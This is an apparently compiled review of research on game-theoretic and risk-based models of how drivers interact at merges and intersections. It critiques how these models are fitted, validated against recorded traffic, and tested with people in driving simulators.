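Researchers can use recordings of ordinary traffic to check whether people drive as a game-theoretic model predicts. According to Rahmani and colleagues, an early study by Kita found that a game between the merging driver and the driver in the main lane explained merging better than a fixed minimum gap did. That supports treating a merge as a game, but it doesn't show which game drivers are playing.

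### Who changes speed first

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for the order of moves in recorded traffic without fitting a game to it. If drivers choose simultaneously, as most Nash models of driving assume, both vehicles should change speed at about the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one vehicle should change speed first and the other follow, and that order should persist.

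A search of six public datasets for pairs of vehicles heading for the same stretch of road found 11,879 events. In 6,313 events, one vehicle was following another in the same lane; in 3,296, one was merging; and in 2,270, the vehicles' paths crossed or converged from different directions. An event counted only if at least one vehicle's speed changed clearly more than it usually did when no other vehicle was involved, so encounters in which both drivers held their speed are missing.

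They then classified each event in four steps:

1. Calculate a reference speed for each vehicle, which allows for bends and stop lines but not for the other vehicle.
2. Find the *onset* of each change, the moment from which the actual speed differs from the reference by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 400 milliseconds.
3. Call the event concurrent if all the onsets fall within 400 milliseconds of each other, sequential if they are further apart, and one-sided if only one vehicle changes speed.
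4. Call a sequential event stable unless the order of the two vehicles reverses at least twice.

The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the datasets:

| Type of event | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided | Stable order, among sequential events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Following** | 45–52% | 41–55% | 0–7% | 80–100% |
| **Merging** | 44–59% | 34–48% | 1–9% | 81–97% |
| **Crossing or converging** | 34–55% | 34–53% | 3–13% | 83–96% |

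Some of the concurrent changes are probably coincidences. If two drivers changed speed at independent random moments during a 2.5-second event, the changes would fall within 400 milliseconds of each other about 29% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.4/2.5)²). Li and colleagues don't compare their figures with such a baseline.

The stable orders are also weaker evidence of leaders and followers than the percentages suggest. The typical event lasted between 2.2 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the dataset, which leaves little time for two reversals. In more than half the events, one driver was following another, and the driver in front seldom has a reason to react to the one behind. The 100% figure comes from a dataset with only 12 following events.

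### Responses faster than human reactions

Li and colleagues checked whether one vehicle's change in speed was followed within two seconds by a new change from the other vehicle. Averaged over the six datasets, this response occurred in 41.4% of the pairs they could assess (95% confidence interval 35.2% to 46.0%).

The 41% is not a measure of how often drivers respond to each other. The calculation leaves out every case in which the second vehicle didn't respond. In the other 59% of cases, the second vehicle had already changed speed before the first one did. The method also seems to count each pair in both directions. If so, an event in which driver B reacts to driver A is counted once as a response (from A to B) and once as an earlier change (from B to A), so the result would be 50% even if B reacted every time.

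About 64% of the detected responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is very fast for a person. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives an average of 0.45 seconds just for recognising a hazard and deciding what to do, with only 2% of values below 0.22 seconds. Accident investigators allow 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for a driver to react by braking, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* puts the average reaction time in normal driving at about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds.

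Most of these responses therefore can't be reactions to the speed change from which they were timed. Both drivers may have reacted to something else, such as a traffic light or a car further ahead. The second driver may also have noticed an indicator or a drift towards the lane marking before the first car's speed changed, or may have expected the manoeuvre.

The onset rule can also shorten the measured lag. Suppose driver A eases off at 0.3 m/s², and one second later driver B reacts by braking at 3 m/s². A's car has slowed by 0.3 m/s after one second, and B's has slowed by the same amount 0.1 seconds later. The measured lag is therefore 0.1 seconds, although B took one second to react.

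*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that response times are hard to measure in everyday traffic because there is often no clear event to time them from. It discusses a proposal to start timing when another road user's behaviour first becomes surprising, and to model the response as a gradual build-up of surprising evidence. This approach requires a model of what the driver expected, so speed data alone are not enough.

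### Timing and the structure of a game

Li and colleagues conclude that Nash and Stackelberg models each suit some encounters, but neither describes them all. But the timing of speed changes only loosely indicates the type of game. In the merge game's wait/keep equilibrium, the driver in the main lane doesn't change speed, so two drivers who play it perfectly can produce a one-sided event. A Stackelberg leader is the driver whose choice the other takes as given, who need not be the first to change speed. If a car on the ramp indicates and holds its speed, the driver behind may brake first and still be the follower. In the strategic layer of Fisac and colleagues' planner, the follower responds within the same half-second step as the leader, so this method could classify their Stackelberg game as concurrent.

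Timing is even weaker evidence of drivers' intentions and payoffs. Two drivers who brake at the same time may both be courteous, or each may be afraid that the other won't stop. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish what drivers know, what they want or how they decide.

The results show that encounters of the same type can unfold differently from one dataset to another. When paths crossed or converged, changes were concurrent in 34% of events in one roundabout dataset and 55% in the nuPlan data. A planner that always treats the ego vehicle as the leader therefore needs separate evidence that other drivers will accept it as the leader.

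### Twenty-five models at one intersection

Sarkar and Czarnecki built 25 complete models of how drivers choose and tested which came closest to the choices people made. A drone filmed 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. For every vehicle turning left or right, they set up a new two-level game each second, in which drivers choose a manoeuvre and then a trajectory. This produced 12,526 games, although another passage in the paper gives about 23,000.

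To choose a manoeuvre, a driver has to consider how others might carry out theirs. The simplest models include one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre. Other models add either the most extreme trajectories that the lane and the range of possible speeds allow, or random variations on the typical one. Drivers compare trajectories using only their own payoffs. Optimistic drivers pick the option with the best possible outcome (*maxmax*), and cautious drivers pick the one with the least bad worst case (*maxmin*).

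For the choice of manoeuvre, there are three families of models:

- Level-0 drivers use the optimistic or cautious rule again, but make errors.
- *Quantal level-k* models mix level-0 drivers with level-1 drivers, who respond to what they expect a level-0 driver to do. "Quantal" means that all of them choose with noisy rationality.
- In *Nash equilibrium with quantal errors*, drivers aim for an equilibrium but sometimes miss it.

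In the Nash family, the probability of an action is

P(action) ∝ exp(−β × smallest loss).

The loss from an action is the payoff a driver gives up by choosing it instead of an equilibrium action, while everyone else keeps to the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the loss is the smallest one across them. In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, drivers also allow for one another's errors.

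The merge game from the first section shows how far apart these models can be. With β at 0.3, they give the following chances that the human keeps speed:

| Model of the human | Chance of keeping speed |
|---|---|
| **Level-0, optimistic** | 65% |
| **Level-0, cautious** | 5% |
| **Level-1, expects an optimistic driver in the other car** | 4% |
| **Level-1, expects a cautious driver in the other car** | 71% |
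| **Nash equilibrium with quantal errors** | 50% |
| **Quantal response equilibrium** | 36% |

The Nash model gives 50% because keeping speed and yielding each belong to an equilibrium, so neither counts as an error. Even if both drivers kept their speed and crashed, neither would have made an error under this model. Games with several equilibria therefore make the model look more accurate than it is whenever a test measures the size of drivers' errors. Sarkar and Czarnecki checked that every manoeuvre game had at least one equilibrium in which each driver takes a definite action, but they don't report how many games had more than one. Rahmani and colleagues say that many driving interactions have several equilibria, and call for tests of whether models select among them realistically.

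### How the models were fitted, and how well they did

To estimate the rationality parameter β, Sarkar and Czarnecki calculated how much payoff each driver lost by not choosing the model's solution. They assumed that these losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/β, so an average loss of 0.02 gives a β of 50. They used a regression to let β vary with the driver's situation, including the stage of the turn, the vehicle's speed, the time until the traffic light changed and whether a pedestrian was present. In the quantal level-k models, they estimated that about half the drivers were level-0 and half were level-1.

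The Nash models that included extreme trajectories fitted best. Their scores on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, were −268 with the cautious trajectory rule and −264 with the optimistic one. The optimistic version had the highest β, about 191. At this β, an action whose payoff is 0.01 below the best action's, on a scale from −0.75 to 1, is 15% as likely to be chosen. An action whose payoff is 0.05 below is about 1/14,000 as likely.

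These two results are not independent. A criterion computed from the probabilities of separate choices can't be negative, so this one is presumably computed from the payoff losses, which β is also based on. A model that counts several actions as error-free would then score better on both measures.

The prediction test avoids this problem because it scores the probability that each model gave to the manoeuvre the driver chose. Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted the models to three quarters of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 30 times. All but one of the Nash models again did better than the level-0 and quantal level-k models. The exception, which used a single typical trajectory, predicted worst of all 25 models.

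One trajectory per manoeuvre may not be enough to find the right equilibrium, because a turn can appear to lead to a collision that the driver could avoid by slowing slightly. For planners that can compute only one, Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend a level-0 or quantal level-k model. With the cautious rule, the extreme trajectories fitted best, but random variations gave better predictions.

The situation affected β more than the choice of model did. In the Nash model with extreme trajectories and the optimistic rule, β averaged 386 for drivers making a right turn but only 28 for drivers preparing to turn left. It was 263 during the last ten seconds of a red light and 38 when a green light had at least ten seconds left. Waiting at a red light is easy to predict with or without a game-theoretic model. The model was least reliable for drivers about to turn left, who often have to judge whether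 oncoming traffic will yield.

Sarkar and Czarnecki also warn against judging safety only by risk figures calculated from the fitted distribution, and recommend examining the circumstances in which unlikely behaviour occurs. Midday traffic at one intersection provides too little data to test the formula's assumption that errors with serious consequences are extremely rare.

### Payoff weights set by hand

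Sarkar and Czarnecki chose the payoff weights instead of estimating them. They gave half the weight to respecting pedestrians' right of way and a quarter each to progress and distance from other vehicles. If real drivers weigh these things differently, the difference counts as error and lowers β.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, give an example that shows how much depends on the weights. A driver is about to turn right while an oncoming vehicle speeds up:

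| | Safety | Progress | Payoff at 50% safety | Payoff at 30% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| **Turn** | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Waiting is the best response if safety has a weight of more than about 39%, and turning is best if the weight is lower. A driver who turns has therefore made an error of 0.25 if the weights are equal, but has acted rationally if safety has a weight of 30%.

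They then searched for weights that would make each observed action rational in 4,396 games at an intersection, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing. They found such weights for every action, whether they assumed Nash equilibrium, the optimistic rule or the cautious rule. Recorded choices therefore can't show which of these models is right when each game can have its own weights.

A stricter scheme did distinguish between the models. It assumes that drivers judge an action by its safety until it is safe enough for them, and then only by progress. Under Nash equilibrium, this scheme could explain 97% of choices at the roundabout and all at the crossing, compared with 57% and 64–67% under the optimistic and cautious rules. But at the intersection, it explained 68% under Nash equilibrium and 72% under the other two.

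Sarkar and colleagues also trained a regression tree to predict the weights in a driver's payoffs from speed, driving task and location. These weights gave more accurate predictions than equal weights on games not used in training, for every game model they tried, whatever it assumed about how drivers reason.

In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) had already warned that a low β may mean that drivers are careless, that they don't mind which option they take, or that the model is wrong. They tested several models on 1,678 games from Waterloo and from intersections in Germany. Quantal level-k matched only 18–44% of drivers' choices, while a simple rule of giving way whenever drivers could wait safely enough matched 82–92%.

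The success of this habit is not surprising, since most people who turn across traffic do give way, but the comparison also favored it. The habit scored a match if any level of caution could produce the driver's choice, whereas quantal level-k had to give that choice a probability of at least 50%. Quantal level-k's β was fixed at 0.5 or 1, values taken from an earlier planner, while Sarkar and Czarnecki's fitted values on a similar payoff scale had mostly been in the tens and hundreds. With β so low, the model chooses almost at random and seldom gives any choice a probability of 50%.

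### Newer fits

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantal response equilibrium to model a driver turning left and an oncoming driver, each of whom chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The rationality parameter depends on the distance to the point where their paths cross. A neural network adjusts this parameter and the payoff weights together until the equilibrium gives the recorded actions a high probability.

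Lian and colleagues report that this model is more realistic than Nash models, which agrees with Sarkar and Czarnecki's finding that drivers' choices are noisy. Their evidence is thin because it comes from 819 video frames at two neighbouring intersections in Florida. They also kept the version of the network that scored best on the test data, which tends to overstate how well a model would perform on new traffic.

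A larger study separates the effect of the game from the effect of the payoffs. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. They compared a Nash game with two versions that used the same kinds of cost. In the independent version, each driver assumes that the others won't react. In the cooperative version, all the drivers minimise their total cost. The table gives average position errors:

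| Version | Fitted to the same vehicles | Predicting other vehicles | Predicting other vehicles that were interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 1.00 m | 7.45 m | 7.62 m |
| **Independent** | 1.03 m | 7.78 m | 8.09 m |
| **Cooperative** | 1.05 m | 7.77 m | 8.04 m |

All three models fitted the traffic almost equally well. The Nash game better predicted vehicles left out of the fitting, and most of its advantage came from interacting vehicles. This supports the idea that drivers anticipate one another while pursuing their own goals. But the game reduced the prediction error by only about 4%, or 6% for interacting vehicles. Most of the remaining error was in timing, which often decides who goes first, although part of it arose because the recordings didn't include the traffic lights. Khakpour and colleagues didn't test a Stackelberg version, so their results don't show whether drivers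 take turns as leader and follower.

They also estimated how long drivers take to perceive one another's movements. The median was 1.31 seconds, which is consistent with the reaction-time studies and much longer than most of the lags in Li and colleagues' data. The estimates varied widely, and for half the drivers tested, changing the delay barely affected the fit.

The recordings were even less useful for estimating how much weight drivers give to avoiding a predicted conflict. Drivers rarely came close enough to each other for this weight to affect their paths, so almost any value fitted. Khakpour and colleagues then simulated 93 conflicts much tighter than the recorded ones. With the weight at 10, 48% ended in a collision, compared with 12% at 1,000. Two versions of the model could therefore fit the recorded traffic about equally well but differ fourfold in how often they crash in tighter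 conflicts.

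## Checking a planner's driver model against recorded driving

A planner based on a plausible theory of driving can still have a driver model that predicts badly. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argue in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that engineers should compare the model with recorded traffic before putting the planner in a car.

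Tests of the whole planner often leave the driver model unexamined. Some simulate the human with another driver model that nobody has compared with real driving. Others have people steer a car seen from above on a screen, without the motion or sense of risk of real driving. Trying an unproven planner on a road could endanger people, and realistic driving simulators are expensive. Comparing the driver model with recorded traffic is cheaper and can reveal a bad model early. Siebinga and colleagues knew of no such comparison for two of the most common models in interaction-aware planners, the Intelligent Driver Model and the model of a driver who maximises learned payoffs.

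### Small errors that contain a crash

The usual way to score a prediction is by its average distance from what the driver did. Rahmani and colleagues give the formula for this *average displacement error*:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖predicted position at t − real position at t‖,

where the sum runs over the T time steps of the prediction.

In an invented example, two cars 1.8 metres wide drive side by side, each in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 1.7 metres between them. One model predicts a driver's path perfectly for four seconds, then has the car drift steadily towards its neighbour until it is 2 metres from its true position. The cars would collide in that prediction, but its average error over the five seconds is only 0.2 metres. A second model keeps the car in its lane but predicts a speed 1 m/s too low. Its error grows to 5 metres and averages 2.5, so the first model scores more than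 twelve times better on average error.

Many benchmarks are even more lenient. *Closing the Loop* (2025) explains that they often let a model make six predictions and score only the closest, with little regard to the probability the model gave each one. A model that gives the real path a 1% chance can therefore have an error of zero, even though a planner using it would prepare for a different path.

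The same problem occurs with plans for the ego vehicle. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that one system's plans were closer to the human driver's path in simulated drives that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in drives it completed (2.0 metres). Scores that count collisions directly seem to do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a score combining collisions, staying on the road and progress ranked systems much as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the paper had complete data for only eight systems.

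*Measuring What Matters* (2025) takes the milder view that distance errors are often sufficient where road users interact little, as on highways. That may be true of steady highway driving, but highway drivers do interact at merges.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, looked for specific behaviours in the predictions of three learned models, using recorded traffic from two US highways. All three models reproduced the tendency of the car with a clear lead to pass the merge point first. They had difficulty, to varying degrees, reproducing adequate gaps and courtesy lane changes, in which a driver on the highway moves over for someone on the ramp. One of the models predicts each car separately, without accounting for the traffic around it, so a model can get the merge order right without representing interaction, since a car that is well ahead will usually arrive first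 anyway.

### Three steps

Siebinga and colleagues propose a workflow that separates what a driver does from how the driver does it:

1. **Select comparable scenes.** Use traffic filmed without the drivers' knowledge, since people may drive differently when they know that someone is recording them. Extract every instance of a manoeuvre automatically, such as all lane changes, instead of picking examples by hand.
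2. **Check the manoeuvre level.** Sort each prediction into exactly one category, such as changing lane, following, colliding or leaving the road, and compare it with what the driver did.
3. **Check the execution level.** For predictions with an acceptable manoeuvre, compare gaps, speeds and timing with those of people doing the same thing.

Driver-model papers call these levels tactical and operational. Their "tactical" level is unrelated to the tactical layer in Fisac and colleagues' planner.

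The sorting in the second step matters because a good gap for following another car is different from a good gap for changing lanes. It also keeps an average from hiding a collision. The acceptable difference between the model and recorded driving depends on the planner, because some planners can drive safely with poor predictions. Siebinga and colleagues recommend setting a limit for each planner and reporting the model's errors even if the planner tolerates them, because someone else may reuse the model.

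### Lane changes on German highways

Siebinga and colleagues tried the workflow on the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which assumes that the human picks the path with the highest payoff. The recordings came from highD, a set of drone videos of traffic at six places on German highways. German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no payoff for obeying that rule, so Siebinga and colleagues used only lane changes to the left, of which they found 5,581.

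The driver's payoff is a weighted sum of four terms: deviation from a preferred speed, position in the lane, closeness to the road edge and closeness to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimated the weights separately for each recorded lane change, producing one simulated driver for each. The calculation converged for 3,279 of them. In 97% of the failures, the estimate tended strongly towards rewarding drivers for *deviating* from their preferred speed. Siebinga and colleagues had set this speed to the highest one recorded for each driver, and they suggest that such a term may be unsuitable for real traffic.

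Each simulated driver then started where the real driver had started, in the same traffic, and knew exactly where every surrounding car would go. All the real drivers had changed lane without a crash. The simulated ones did this:

| Outcome | Simulated drivers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed lane** | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| **Collided** | 875 | 26.7% |
| **Followed the car ahead** | 593 | 18.1% |
| **Left the road** | 493 | 15.0% |

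The model reproduced about 24% of the 5,581 lane changes, a total that includes the recordings for which learning failed. Some of the runs counted as collisions may be ones in which the driver changed lane first, because any run with a collision was counted that way.

If the driver model predicts a crash that won't happen, the ego vehicle may brake unnecessarily. If the ego vehicle is approaching in the left lane, wrongly predicting that a driver will stay in lane is more dangerous, because the planner may speed up just as the driver pulls out.

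At the execution level, Siebinga and colleagues compared two safety margins at the moment of changing lane. The *time gap*, the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, averaged 0.85 seconds for the model and 1.05 seconds for people. The *time to collision* is the same distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Its inverse averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for people, corresponding to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds. Both margins varied widely, so these differences are fairly small compared with the spread, with standardised effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.30.

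The simulated drivers who stayed in lane mostly closed in on the car ahead and tailgated it, whereas human drivers let the gap grow and shrink around a preferred size. A planner that predicted such aggressive driving might drive more cautiously than necessary.

### How learning produced the collisions

Many of the collisions occur because the learned model gives closeness to other cars a low weight. A driver who moves left to overtake often gets closer to a car in the left lane. The closeness term penalizes this, so the learning procedure can fit the lane change only by making the weight low. Even then, the left lane has a slightly lower payoff than the right, so the simulated driver stays in the right lane. The same low weight applies to the slower car ahead, so the simulated driver runs into it.

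Hand-picked weights would probably have produced badly timed lane changes. Learning the weights made the flawed term's effect worse, because it adjusted them to fit manoeuvres that the term couldn't describe. Siebinga and colleagues expect the same trouble in other models with distance-based terms. They recommend terms based on quantities that drivers are known to respond to, such as time to collision.

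But other features of the set-up may also have contributed. The simulated drivers planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, because Siebinga and colleagues kept the original planner's five steps but made each step as long as one video frame. With sideways acceleration limited to 1.63 m/s², a car driving straight can move only about 3 centimetres sideways in that time. The model could adjust its path toward a higher payoff nearby, but it couldn't compare being in one lane with being in the other. It also couldn't account for the benefit of entering a slow left lane to get past a truck further ahead.

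The vehicle dynamics were crude as well. Each car was a point that could accelerate forwards at up to 20 m/s², far more than an ordinary car can manage. The learning stage assumed that drivers set their speed directly, but the simulated drivers that used the learned weights controlled acceleration. Each simulated driver also learned from a single lane change.

Every recording contained a lane change, so the test could not detect false predictions of a lane change. A model that always predicted one would have scored 100% at the manoeuvre level. A fuller test would add scenes in which the driver stayed in lane.

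The case study is strong evidence against this version of the model and weaker evidence against learned payoffs in general. It doesn't show how often Sadigh and colleagues' planner would fail, because Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a planner.

### Pairs of people at a merge

The same group also built a driver model on a different principle, using data from an experiment with human drivers. In Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, two people at a time drove cars on separate roads that joined into one. Each saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the acceleration of their own car. They took control 50 metres before the merge point, at about 10 m/s, and would collide if neither changed speed. Neither had right of way, and they had to wait 20 seconds after a collision. Nine pairs each completed 110 merges, ten from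 each of 11 combinations of starting position and speed.

The starting conditions largely determined who went first. In ten of the 11 combinations, the two drivers started at different positions or speeds. In five of those ten, the same side went first in every merge that didn't end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. Nobody controls starting positions in recorded traffic, so a driver who lets someone in may look courteous when they were just further back. An estimate of a driver's social preferences, like the angle in Schwarting and colleagues' planner, is reliable only if the model accounts correctly for where the cars started.

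People also tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch abruptly to another. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers keep a good enough plan until something makes it unsuitable. This contradicts driver models that search for the best action many times a second. It is less of a problem for games in which each driver makes one decision about who goes first, or reconsiders only occasionally.

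### A model based on risk

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, propose a framework based on plans that are good enough. They object that game theory assumes perfectly rational players, leaves out communication and usually offers only a few discrete actions. These objections don't apply equally to every game-theoretic planner. Noisy rationality relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality, planners that infer intentions from motion already use part of what drivers communicate, and many equilibrium solvers allow continuous accelerations.

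Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, turned the framework into a model of the merging experiment. Each simulated driver works as follows:

1. The driver plans to hold one acceleration, chosen for comfort and for staying near the preferred speed.
2. The driver observes the other car's position, speed and recent accelerations, and forms a belief about where it could be over the next six seconds. Movement is the only form of communication, so slowing down tells the other driver that they can probably go first.
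3. The plan and the belief together give a probability of collision, which is the *perceived risk*.
4. If the risk exceeds the driver's upper threshold, the driver chooses a new acceleration that reduces it. If it stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns towards the preferred speed.

The thresholds differ between drivers and shift slightly with the cars' relative position and speed. In one pair, the upper thresholds were 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. If the shifts are ignored, a perceived risk of 0.55 would make the left driver act while the right driver carried on. In the experiment, the left driver of this pair did most of the collision avoidance, usually by slowing down, and the right driver hardly changed speed. The model can therefore determine who gives way without calculating an equilibrium.

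In 990 simulated merges, the model had 29 collisions, compared with 28 for people. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 for people. The model also reproduced the abrupt changes in acceleration and, for most pairs, how much each driver contributed.

The model was less accurate in the details. Its gaps for particular pairs and starting conditions matched people's only loosely, and differences in speed had less effect on who went first than among people. Simulated drivers occasionally braked to a standstill after misreading each other, which no person did.

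Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to each driver's change in speed one second after taking control. They didn't fit the gaps directly, so the close match in average gap supports the model. However, most drivers committed as soon as they took control, so the first second already contains much of the information about who will go first. The researchers also tuned the noise by hand to resemble the human data, and compared the model with the same merges they had used to fit it. They didn't test a game-theoretic model on those merges, so the results don't show that risk thresholds predict merging better than a game-theoretic model does.

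The collision rate is also far from realistic. People crashed in one merge out of 35, presumably because a crash meant only a short wait and they had just 50 metres to avoid it. Matching that rate doesn't show that the model would predict crashes on a real road.

Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, extended the model to include steering and a highway ramp. They simulated 900 merges from nine starting conditions and compared them with people's decisions in an earlier driving-simulator study. In both the simulations and the study, the merging driver went first more often when the initial gap was larger and less often when the difference in speed was larger. But in three of the nine conditions, the model's results differed substantially from people's.

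The outcome was also extremely sensitive to noise in what the simulated drivers observed. The merging driver always went first in some conditions when there was too little noise, and the collision rate became unrealistic when there was too much. A model this sensitive can't yet be used to estimate how often merges end in a crash.

### Prediction and intervention

Passing at both levels would show only that a driver model can predict how people drive around other people. A planner uses the model to predict how a driver would respond if the ego vehicle merged now, and how the same driver would respond if it waited. Recordings can be misleading about the difference between these responses because the people in them chose when to merge.

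Suppose that half the drivers in the main lane are willing to make room and yield to a merging car 95% of the time, while the other half yield 40% of the time. People on the ramp can partly tell them apart, so they merge in front of 80% of the willing drivers and 20% of the unwilling ones. In the recordings, four merges out of five are then in front of a willing driver, and the other driver yields in 84% of merges. An ego vehicle that merged without noticing the difference would meet both kinds equally often, and only 67.5% would yield. In the notation of causal inference,

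P(yield | merge) = 0.84, but P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.675,

where "do" means that something other than the usual cues determines the action. A model that predicts 84% fits the recordings perfectly, but for this ego vehicle the chance that the driver doesn't yield is twice as high as predicted, at 32.5% instead of 16%.

More recordings of the same kind would only make the 84% figure more precise. Adding the cues that people on the ramp used would help the model tell the two kinds of driver apart. Drone footage shows whether a driver has started to ease off, but not where the driver is looking.

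Drivers may also respond to an automated vehicle in ways that don't appear in recordings of human traffic, because they recognise it or because it moves differently from a car driven by a person. Rahmani and colleagues recommend testing whether simulated road users react plausibly to one another. Such tests can rule out absurd reactions, but choosing between two plausible ones requires measuring how people respond.

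The most direct way to get those measurements is to vary the ego vehicle's action independently of the traffic. In a coupled simulator, experimenters can set the starting positions and speeds and have software drive one of the cars, so that it merges early or late at random. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication* (2024) models people responding to an automated vehicle as accumulating noisy evidence about its distance and time of arrival, with an initial bias towards going. The model can predict responses to any pattern of speeding up and slowing down, but its predictions for unfamiliar patterns would need separate testing.

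On public roads, an operator could randomise choices that are safe either way, such as whether to start a merge half a second earlier or later. If drivers yield 67.5% of the time, about 340 merges of one kind would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. The test would have to include situations in which the planner would normally wait but could merge safely. Otherwise, it would have the same selection bias as the recordings.

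Ordinary logs from automated vehicles can also help. A planner that merges only when the other driver seems cooperative biases the data in the same way as a human who does so, but engineers can record exactly which information the planner used. They can then compare encounters in which that information was nearly the same but the planner acted differently, for example after a software update. For merging models, Siebinga and colleagues also want many more recordings of encounters between just two cars, with varied starting positions and speeds, because existing datasets usually have other traffic nearby.

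Randomised merges are much less useful for measuring rare responses. If one driver in 10,000 accelerates into a merging car, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 merges will include no such driver. Simulators can stage encounters that would be too dangerous on a road, but participants know they can't get hurt.

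## Experiments with human drivers in simulators

In a driving simulator, researchers can choose what an automated car does and measure how a person responds. They can do the same with physical cars, but *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), which presents a tool for putting people into simulated tests of planners, describes physical tests as often costly, risky and hard to scale. Most evidence about how people respond to game-theoretic planners therefore comes from simulators.

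### First tests of influence

Sadigh and colleagues tested whether their planner, which treats the human as a pure follower, could change how people drive. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to control a car shown from above on a screen. In the control condition, the automated car's payoff covered ordinary goals such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the other, it also rewarded an intended effect on the human. When the payoff penalised the human's speed, the automated car merged in front of people and they drove significantly more slowly. People also moved left or right as intended when the car blocked the other lanes, and significantly more of them went first at an intersection when the payoff encouraged it. Their responses went in the predicted direction but didn't match the driver model exactly.

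*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines this planner with one that probes the other driver. For example, the car might inch forward at an intersection to find out whether the driver is paying attention. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a test with eight people, who drove either attentively or while distracted. The analysis relied mostly on comparing averaged paths by eye, and the only systematic results were for coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded.

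These experiments show that people respond to such a car, at least in short encounters, but not that it is safer than a predict-then-plan system. In the test with ten drivers, the two conditions differed in the car's payoff, and the researchers measured speed, position and order of crossing. A later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, states that the user studies suggest such cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections "safely and efficiently", but the studies are too small to support the claim about safety.

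### The planner disguised as a human driver

Scarì and colleagues gave a version of the same planner a more demanding test. They argue that developers usually judge a planner by how well its own car does and overlook the person in the other car. Their framework divides an encounter into four domains, and they chose one measure for each:

| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
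| **Interaction effect** | Trust, comfort and sense of safety | Perceived safety, which people reported with buttons on the steering wheel |
| **Interaction perception** | Whether people can understand and predict the car | Questionnaire about differences between cars |
| **Interaction effort** | Mental and physical work for the human | Time spent looking at the other car |
| **Interaction ability** | How well the automated car adapts and completes its task | Collisions, and who merged in front |

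Twenty people took part in ten pairs, each person using a virtual-reality headset, steering wheel and pedals. One car was on a highway and the other on a ramp. Cruise control held their speeds until the merging lane began, and then the drivers took over. Everyone completed 10 practice drives and 40 recorded ones. In half of the recorded drives the planner controlled the other car, but participants believed they were always driving with each other.

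The planner was not exactly the original. Scarì and colleagues gave it a more realistic vehicle model, changed its limits on acceleration and steering, and re-tuned its payoff weights. The drives ended in 14 collisions:

| Participant's position | With a human | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Highway** | 2 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| **Ramp** | 1 of 200 | 6 of 200 |

The reported collision rates were 1% with humans and 3% with the planner, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two human conditions probably share the same drives, because ten pairs with 20 joint drives each make only 200. If so, there were three collisions in 200 drives between humans (1.5%) and 11 in 400 with the planner (2.75%).

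The other measures showed clearer differences. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, whichever lane they were in. Scarì and colleagues interpret this as extra workload, but they added up looking time over the whole encounter, so the result could also mean that these merges took longer. When the merging car crossed the lane marking, participants reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often if the planner was driving the other car.

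Each car had its own colour, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. They described the automated cars as unpredictable, abrupt or aggressive. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Seven of the 13 said they became more cautious in response, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. A driver model in which people give way to an assertive car would fit the cautious participants but not those who took the initiative.

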